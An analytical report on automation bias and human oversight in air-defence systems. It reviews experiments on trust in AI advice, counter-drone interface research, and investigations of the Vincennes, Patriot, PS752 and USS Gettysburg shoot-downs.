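*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

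The supposed AI gave right or wrong advice at random, so it was about 50% reliable. The instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in testing, but the description did not affect how often its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices tend to distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better balanced. However, the rate includes changes to correct answers as well as to incorrect ones. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so their willingness to take advice was not clearly a bias.

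Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
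| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (statistical estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but just as averse to correct advice. The second conclusion is doubtful because their count of rounds with AI advice seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets, five rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 516. A cadet who was right, received the same answer from the AI and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice.

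If the AI was right in half of these rounds and first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets would have had about 59 wrong first answers that the AI could correct, and they accepted 29 of the corrections, or about half. Civilians would have accepted 78 out of 382, or about a fifth. On this rough estimate, the cadets made better use of good advice than the civilians did, as well as resisting bad advice. The exact shares are uncertain because practice had no time limit, so first answers in the real rounds were probably less accurate.

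It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped. But the difference remained after they controlled for each person's background in AI, and that background did not predict errors, which fits poorly with Horowitz and Kahn's curve. The difference may also reflect West Point's selection of its students, or the fact that the civilians took the test three years earlier.

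### Whether experts catch more errors

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it. Despite their professional experience, their performance in this main task dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. Automation that missed conflicts showed a marginal tendency to do more harm than automation that gave false alarms.

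Experts may still do better than volunteers if the task resembles their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without such evidence all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Where other studies of such experts did find bias, it was much weaker. But the experts and the volunteers did different tasks, so the survey can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the task.

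Newer evidence also raises doubts about whether a human check improves the result at all. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and they occurred where the AI was better than the people. Where the AI was not better, the combination did better than either alone. Wilson and colleagues argue that "human in the loop" is often an empty assurance.

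A person who checks a more accurate machine can lower its accuracy. For example, a machine might identify 95% of aircraft correctly and a person 80%, with independent errors. If the person's view always prevails, the pair is right 80% of the time. If a weapon fires only when both call the target hostile, it fires at 1% of friendly aircraft instead of 5%, but at 76% of hostile ones instead of 95%. Requiring agreement therefore suits a base beside an international airport better than one under a mass drone attack.

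### Long watches

Most of these experiments keep participants busy. The cadets, for example, had to identify an aircraft in every round of a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. A crew on the loop may spend a whole night watching a system without having to intervene. Attention declines during such watches, and operators may gradually lose track of what the system is doing and why. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop, even if the operator can still intervene.

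If a system labels 50 tracks an hour and gets 99.9% of them right, an operator will see 400 labels in an eight-hour shift, and two shifts out of three will pass without an error. Rovira's participants encountered an error in at least one case out of five, and Horowitz and Kahn's in half of the rounds with advice, so both groups had far more reason to stay alert than this operator would.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examine the first failure after a run of correct performance. They distinguish wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, which exposes complacency. The difference matters for air defence because an operator can check a wrong label but must find the drone unaided when advice is missing. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission because participants never had to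 act without a prompt.

Requiring approval for every engagement may keep people more aware than letting them watch and veto. Wilson and colleagues cite "management by consent", an idea from aviation research, which requires pilots to be involved and so to have some awareness of what the aircraft is doing. But people can also start approving out of habit, especially if the last few hundred recommendations were all correct.

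### Interfaces for counter-drone operators

Doroftei and colleagues at Belgium's Royal Military Academy examine what operators need from their screens. They draw on simulations, systems in use and trials from two European projects, COURAGEOUS and COURAGEOUS², which tested counter-drone systems from several manufacturers. They pool their findings across systems without naming any of them, to protect participants' confidentiality.

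It recommends keeping the map, tracks and alerts always visible, opening sensor views only when needed, and placing logs further back in the interface. Each track should show how old and how uncertain its data are, for example by fading when no new detection arrives. Selecting a track should point a camera at it in one action. An important alert should show the latest camera image, the track's recent history and any radio identification together. The operator should be able to replay the last 15 to 30 seconds, which helps after an interruption or when a drone disappears behind a building.

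Alerts should reflect both how serious the threat might be and how certain the software is. When many tracks appear at once, the display should group the less important ones and keep the labels on the most dangerous ones steady. This reduces workload, but if the software has wrongly classified an attack drone as a bird, it may put the drone in the group that the operator is least likely to look at. None of the recommended features would reliably reveal that error.

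The paper says that pointing cameras with a single action and gathering the evidence in one place had a "clear, measurable impact", but it gives no measurements, participant numbers or statistical tests. It therefore offers informed advice from people who have seen many systems, but can't show how many errors a better screen would prevent. Much of the advice also concerns civilian sites, where operators usually detect a drone and call the police or the military instead of firing at it.

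Doroftei and colleagues propose useful measurements, including the time from an alert to its acknowledgement, from selecting a track to seeing it on camera, and from the alert to a confirmed decision. Published measurements would replace guesses such as 20 seconds per approval. But an operator can shorten all three times by approving everything immediately, so trials should also count how many planted errors the operator catches.

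Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give similar advice in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, based on 120 articles and two rounds of comments from 8 and then 13 practitioners. Their 14 design rules include making technology no more assertive than necessary. They also favour graphs and continuous data over simple categories when a situation is complex and uncertain, which fits Rovira's finding that neutral information did less harm than a recommendation. However, a crew with only seconds to decide may still need simple categories.

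### How well the remedies work

The Canadian experiments provide the best evidence that showing people the device's reliability helps. A third experiment, which Bryant also summarises, tested ways of doing this. Participants told friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as reliability fell, and they relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol combined reliability and identity than when the two were shown separately.

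The West Point results show the danger of a misleading display. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgement, and in service it often would be, but paying attention to stated reliability helps only if the statement is true. In the experiment, the description was no guide to the adviser's reliability, and the cadets had no way of knowing that.

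Reliability figures for a counter-drone system need to be accurate for the place and night in question, because the share of "hostile" labels that are false changes with the number of friendly and civil aircraft nearby. The figures may also be hard to obtain. Jamieson, one of the researchers behind the Canadian experiments, says in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that people do not want to disclose how reliable their systems are because the information is sensitive.

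The argument for including deliberate errors in training is strong, but the evidence is mostly indirect. A trainee who sees 100 labels from a machine that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of seeing no error at all, so instructors have to plant some. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This suggests that experience of failure keeps people alert, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts once the trainee returns to a machine that is almost always right. Too many planted errors could also teach crews to distrust a good system. The cadets' results can't settle the matter, because nobody assigned people at random to military or civilian education.

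Horowitz and Kahn's participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, which is one way to stop a recommendation from shaping a first judgement. Neither their experiment nor the West Point one included a group that saw the advice before answering, so neither could measure the benefit of giving an answer first. *Disagreements help team perception, study finds* (2020) describes research on teams that identified armoured vehicles using only their training and each other, and suggests that disagreement within a team may help soldiers identify objects.

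An independent check also takes time. If it adds 10 seconds to a 20-second approval, one operator can clear six drones instead of ten in 202 seconds, and one instead of two in 45 seconds. A commander could require the check only for tracks that might be manned aircraft, where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Trained crews under attack

Random assignment lets an experiment show that a change in the machine's advice caused a change in people's errors. Rovira's result is therefore useful to designers even if the participants had never seen a radar screen. The size of the effect may differ for a battery crew, who could kill an airliner's passengers by firing or die because they waited, while a student loses nothing by picking the wrong unit on a map.

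*Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (2008) lists stress, lack of sleep, poor situational awareness, emotions and lack of training as main factors in past friendly fire, and adds that expecting an enemy can lead soldiers to see one. Two experiments in Bryant's summary reproduce a small part of this. In one, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a virtual village in four blocks of 12 encounters. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile figures. They did not become significantly better at recognising real enemies, and they mistook friends or neutral figures for enemies slightly more often. The warning was a sentence on a screen. A night of explosions could have a larger effect, but the experiment did not measure how much larger.

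In the other experiment, Bryant and Smith gave some friendly figures features that participants associated with enemies. When these features were conspicuous, participants shot more friendly figures. Crews face a similar difficulty when both sides fly the same model of drone.

Real crews also have advantages over civilians at a screen. They know their equipment, have practised together, and may know when a friendly helicopter is due back. Civilian error rates could therefore overstate or understate those of real crews, and no fixed correction can convert one into the other. A better test would put serving crews on their own consoles for a full shift, with mostly harmless traffic, rare planted errors and realistic orders.

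Those orders matter because even an unbiased crew can follow a wrong label. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures may call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of the 2003 Patriot accidents, in which established practice favoured the automatic settings.

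## The Vincennes and Patriot investigations

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These are the best-documented cases of crews making fatal mistakes with highly automated air defences. Unlike the participants in laboratory experiments, the crews believed they were under attack and had very little time to respond.

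### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded its radar data on tape, so investigators could compare the crew's memories with the recordings. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the resulting report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe.

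The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iraq had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, and American captains had since received clearer orders that they need not wait for an enemy to fire first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. When Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, the Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats. One of its guns then jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim another that books and loose equipment fell off the crew's desks in the combat information centre.

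The table gives approximate times in GMT and distances in nautical miles (1.85 km).

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 miles, with a civilian-type IFF reply | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | The ship starts sending radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
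| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its task-force commander that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out "possible" commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, an operator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles, which hit at 13,500 feet |

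The report of an F-14 probably began with a real signal from another aircraft. Military aircraft use IFF Mode II, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. The airliner replied only in Mode III. The identification supervisor was using a separate IFF display that picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the target moved. He left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that the Mode II reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground and been carried to the ship by unusual atmospheric conditions. The main Aegis computers, which matched each reply to a track, never recorded Mode II from the airliner.

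Another operator then added the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens in front of the captain, so the crew's mistake now appeared on the display. These screens could not show live altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. One screen showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. The airliner was inside the airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre, but the captain thought this position was unusual for a commercial flight.

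### The descent that did not happen

In the last minute before the launch, the sailor coordinating air-track information repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, reportedly shouting by the end, although it was climbing the whole time. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at the altitude readout on his own console. He later testified that he had reacted to people he considered reliable and had no reason to doubt.

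Nobody has fully explained these reports. Fogarty thought the sailor might have misread his display or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Medical officers suggested stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more weight on the display, which showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to remember earlier numbers and compare them during a gun battle.

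Ding also discusses a theory that the crew looked up the wrong aircraft. The airliner's track number was 4474 until Aegis changed it to 4131, and 4474 then went to a distant American aircraft. Fogarty rejected a track mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That does not rule out confusion over 4474, and his timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 at about 06:52 and getting an aircraft 110 miles away. Investigators could not recover what the captain and his adviser had selected on their consoles, so the theory remains unproven.

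The crew's memories of the aircraft's altitude are unreliable. Several sailors recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or before the launch, but according to the tapes the aircraft reached that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe also gave the public a mistaken account at first, announcing that the aircraft had been diving and outside its normal corridor.

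Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft as hostile anyway. The timing partly supports Crowe. The captain first heard that the aircraft was descending only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, but he had been hearing about an F-14 for more than three minutes.

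### Who authorised the shot

People made every decision that led to the launch. Captain Will Rogers's crew asked the task-force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to agree to an engagement. Less agreed but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. He was aboard a ship in Bahrain without a usable live data link, so he could not check the identification himself. Rogers held fire after the aircraft came within 20 miles, then turned the firing key when it was about 10 miles away, about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he had first heard of it.

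Aegis can also act on preset rules, which the US Navy calls doctrine statements. The crew enters conditions such as speed, altitude and IFF reply, and the computers apply the rule to every track that meets them. A rule may assign an identity or, in the most automatic setting, launch a missile unless someone intervenes. In the released investigation report, the section on the ship's preset rules is blank, but the timeline shows a sailor asking for spoken confirmation of the order to engage and then pressing a "firing authorize" button, so the Vincennes was operating with a human in the loop. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers' data.

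The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner, and the frigate's captain judged it harmless. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims and telling an officer, who did not remember hearing this. The released timeline records no such message to the Vincennes.

The Vincennes crew also had reason from experience to expect a military aircraft. In the month before the accident, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only 2 were airliners. The airliner's failure to reply was only weak further evidence that it was military. Fogarty thought that its pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

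### A Tornado classified as a missile

A Patriot battery destroyed the British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003 as it was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the British inquiry reconstructed the mistake.

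Patriot's software classified missiles partly by their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Patriot crew then saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF challenge and received no answer. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that the battery had followed those rules.

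The aircraft's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) had passed a ground check before the flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew did not know about the fault, so they could not follow the procedures for aircraft without IFF. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but Mode 1 would not have helped if the aircraft's whole IFF unit had lost power.

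The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. The board could not understand why the problem had never received enough support for a proper solution.

Other units might have recognised the Tornado, but the battery had weak links to them. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This left it without the wider air picture and may have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. The planners who set the Tornado's return route had not considered the Patriot batteries' positions.

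The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal (2004), citing US Central Command, reports that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. The British inquiry described them as fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew.

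### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second check before a Patriot battery fired. They put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode, so the battery could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s and led the Army's later work on operator vigilance.

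According to Hawley, on 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted them to prepare, but in automatic mode the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the supposed missile and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18.

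Central Command gave a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and that their agreement made them more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary did not explain how they had confused a jet with a much faster missile.

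The two accounts call for different remedies. If Hawley is right, the officer needed a clear warning that making a launcher ready would cause it to fire, whereas if Central Command is right that he intended to fire, he needed better evidence about the target. Hawley's account at least explains where the missile track came from. Ding also reports that Patriot radars operating close together could produce "ghost tracks" while following the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report may have been a result of the same interference rather than independent confirmation.

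### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and two firings at friendly aircraft. It judged eight of the missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were therefore mistaken. Hawley uses the same total but describes all 11 as engagements of ballistic missiles, although the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

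Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, or 25%. In the third, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar had locked on to the aircraft. That was a serious identification failure, but the battery did not fire, so the incident does not belong in a count of Patriot's mistaken engagements.

The number of interceptors fired is less certain. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes Central Command's count of nine missiles destroyed and another six that Patriot batteries did not engage because of where the missiles were expected to land. Central Command had not announced how many interceptors the batteries had fired. The Defense Science Board's public summary gives no total either, but it lists a briefing on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests at least 15 volleys. An engagement can involve more than one interceptor,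 so a launch count above 11 would not contradict the total of 11 engagements.

The 18% is the share of Patriot's engagements that were mistaken, not the probability that it would shoot at a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was one mistaken engagement for every 20,500 sorties. Mistakes were a large share of engagements because friendly flights outnumbered engaged Iraqi missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. If Patriot had engaged 200 real missiles and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 1%.

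### Hawley on poorly trained crews

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto fully automated". Even if the crew has the power to stop an engagement, it cannot use that power well without knowing when the software is likely to be wrong.

Hawley traces much of the problem to Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks are common, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Army at first advised against using it. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army relied on it more while reducing training and crew experience. Hawley warned about the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper.

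Hawley says crews should accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to question it. Their training should include difficult, ambiguous cases as well as standard drills, and the Army should keep operators in the job long enough to become experts. He also recommends that developers test designs with experienced users early enough to change the designs. He still supports a high level of automation against a large missile attack.

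He is less optimistic about training than these recommendations suggest. He writes that people are very poor at supervising automated systems, and that he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. Better training might reduce mistakes without making operators a reliable safeguard. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked an IFF reply and the wider air picture, which training would not have provided.

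Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's help, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This plausibly describes many watches, but it explains the Tornado accident poorly, because that battery had engaged a ballistic missile the day before and had dozens of tracks to monitor.

### Training, software or a shrinking human role

Ding argues that the Pentagon's way of buying software made both accidents more likely. In the usual "waterfall" process, a contractor settles the requirements, designs and builds the system, and tests it near the end, so operators often discover problems when it is too late or too expensive to change the design. Hawley makes the same criticism, but Ding places more responsibility on procurement officials and contractors than on military training.

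The Aegis display is good evidence for this. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its builder, RCA, told Ding that he had argued during development for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended looking into the same feature after the accident. Operational tests of Patriot had already shown that its software could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not correct the problem or include it in operator training.

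In Ding's clearest example, a software timing error in 1991 stopped a Patriot battery from firing at a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Better judgement at that moment would not have helped. Engineers knew about the error and had a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

The waterfall process was typical of American military software, so it cannot by itself explain why these crews fired and others did not. Ding contrasts this process with the development of flight-planning software for the 2021 Kabul evacuation, which developers adapted quickly with help from users. That operation lasted 17 days and did not involve a weapon, so it is limited evidence that the same method would prevent mistaken shoot-downs.

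Bode and Watts's account of a general shift to passive supervision fits Patriot well, because its crews had learned to trust the software and had little other information. It fits the Vincennes poorly, because that crew took an active part in identifying the aircraft, and relying more on the computers might have saved the aircraft.

The Tornado inquiry also weakens Bode and Watts's claim that what operators can do at the moment of firing matters more than earlier decisions. The broad missile criteria, missing codes, rules of engagement and return route all dated from before the aircraft appeared. Narrower criteria might have prevented the accident even with the same crew. Hawley's explanation still has some merit, because a crew trained to recognise false alarms might have waited long enough for the software to correct itself.

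### How the Army and Navy used automation

In these accidents, the Army had given Patriot's software a larger role than the Navy had given Aegis. Patriot's automatic mode was close to all or nothing, and its crews learned to react quickly and trust it. Aboard the Vincennes, the captain controlled the firing key and had time to consult an admiral. The Navy's arrangement gave people more chances to stop the launch, but they shared the same wrong information.

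The 17 positions in the Vincennes's main air-defence team should have provided several checks, but sailors struggled to pass information over a crowded internal voice network, and the air-warfare adviser also had to report to headquarters by radio. An officer who had not completed his qualification was running the console team. The ship had left for the Gulf at five days' notice and missed two of the usual preparatory exercises, although Fogarty considered its training adequate.

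Hawley cites the Navy's submarines and aircraft-carrier decks as examples of organisations that manage dangerous technology well, and he writes that Patriot units did not meet that standard. His examples do not show that Aegis crews met it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how another Navy cruiser mistook an American jet for an anti-ship missile in December 2024.

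The comparison also has limits because the accidents happened 15 years apart and involved different threats, but it suggests that the two services needed different corrections. Patriot crews needed more reason and information to question the software, while the Vincennes's officers needed to check their colleagues' reports against the software's data.

### What changed afterwards

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large Aegis screens and find a way to make the separate IFF display follow the selected track. He also wanted ships to practise with simulated airliners near hostile targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. No one faced disciplinary action. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare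 adviser, but Carlucci ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

Fogarty proposed that radio warnings include an aircraft's IFF code and position so that the pilot could tell whom the ship was addressing. Crist rejected his wording because he thought a revision already in use was adequate.

After the F/A-18 accident, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so there is little evidence of whether the restriction improved the defence overall. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission.

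The Army later added more oversight to engagement decisions and taught operators to question the software's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Royal Air Force planned to fit newer IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007.

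### What the accidents leave uncounted

Investigators examined these cases because people had died. They did not collect a comparable set of engagements in which the crew stopped a software error or the software helped when the crew was wrong. Hawley mentions reports of near misses in 1991, and Ding writes that pilots in 2003 feared flying near Patriot because its radars often locked on to them, but neither gives a count.

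The number of friendly aircraft shot down therefore can't show how often the software misidentified one. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft in 2003, but that figure doesn't count decisions to fire. Calculating a useful error rate would require knowing how many times the software labelled a friendly aircraft hostile and what the crew did each time.

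Even the investigated cases have gaps. Fogarty had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor its wreckage. The Defense Science Board, whose full report was classified, found there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot accidents. The British inquiry took 12 months, partly because US technical data came in a format that British systems could not easily use, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*.

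## Mistaken shoot-downs from 2014 to 2026

In five prominent incidents between July 2014 and December 2026, forces fired at or targeted the wrong aircraft. No investigator has reported that a weapon chose its target and fired by itself in any of them. They therefore give less support to the view that automation causes mistaken shoot-downs than the Patriot accidents of 2003 do, since both of those began with a false target produced by the software. Official investigators have completed their work on three of the five incidents. The other two happened in the war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and the only evidence on them is short official statements and press reports.

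### Two airliners

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board identified the type of weapon, and a Dutch-led criminal investigation traced the launcher to a Russian anti-aircraft brigade. A full Buk battery has a separate search radar and command vehicle, but each launcher has its own radar and can fire without them. The launcher's identification friend or foe (IFF) system checks for a friendly military reply, which an airliner cannot give. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022 and thought it likely that the crew had meant to hit a military aircraft. Investigators have not publicly established what the crew saw on their screen or how long they took to decide, so MH17 provides little evidence about automation.

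The evidence on Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 is much better. Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot it down on 8 January 2020, minutes after take-off from Tehran, and killed 176 people. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected a counter-attack. The final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, published in 2021, reconstructs what happened at the missile unit.

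The unit operated a Tor, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. The vehicle had moved, which meant the crew had to realign the system with north, and they left an error of about 107 degrees. An aircraft south-east of the vehicle, at a true bearing of 143 degrees, therefore appeared to the south-west, at 250 degrees. The airliner was on a normal departure from the international airport, but the operator saw an object approaching from a direction where he had no reason to expect one.

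About 25 seconds after detecting the target, the operator tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He waited about 20 seconds for an answer, decided that the target was a threat and launched a missile, then launched another about 30 seconds later. Iranian procedure did not allow an operator to fire if he could not reach the command centre, but the Tor could fire without the centre's consent. Soon after the shoot-down, the commander of the Guards' aerospace force said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. By the board's timeline, he had longer, about 45 seconds from detection to the first launch, though he may have felt that he had only seconds once he believed he was looking at a cruise missile.

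The heading error explains the false direction but not the whole mistake. It did not affect the height or speed readings, and the airliner was climbing steadily, which is unusual for a cruise missile on its way to a target. The military also had better information, because it had required civil flights to get its clearance before starting their engines that morning and had cleared PS752.

Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so its account should be read with some caution. A Canadian government forensic team examined the case separately and found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It criticised Iran for offering little proof of the heading error and the lost message. It also refused to blame one operator, because senior officials had left the airspace open to airliners during a military alert.

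### The Gettysburg loses track of its own jets

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Like the Vincennes, it used the Aegis combat system. The US Navy released its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out, so most of this account comes from journalists quoting the released text.

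On the evening of 21 December the carrier launched strikes against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network on which American ships and aircraft exchange tracks and positions, then failed for about three hours. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders switched some strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors about it.

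According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a new watch was taking over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre as those jets came back to land, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The ship's IFF and the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead were both malfunctioning. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and when two F/A-18s appeared on their screens as "unknown", they took them for anti-ship missiles.

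The Gettysburg fired two missiles at about 23:25 GMT, roughly a minute apart. The two men in the first jet saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them, just before it hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet and fell into the sea. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

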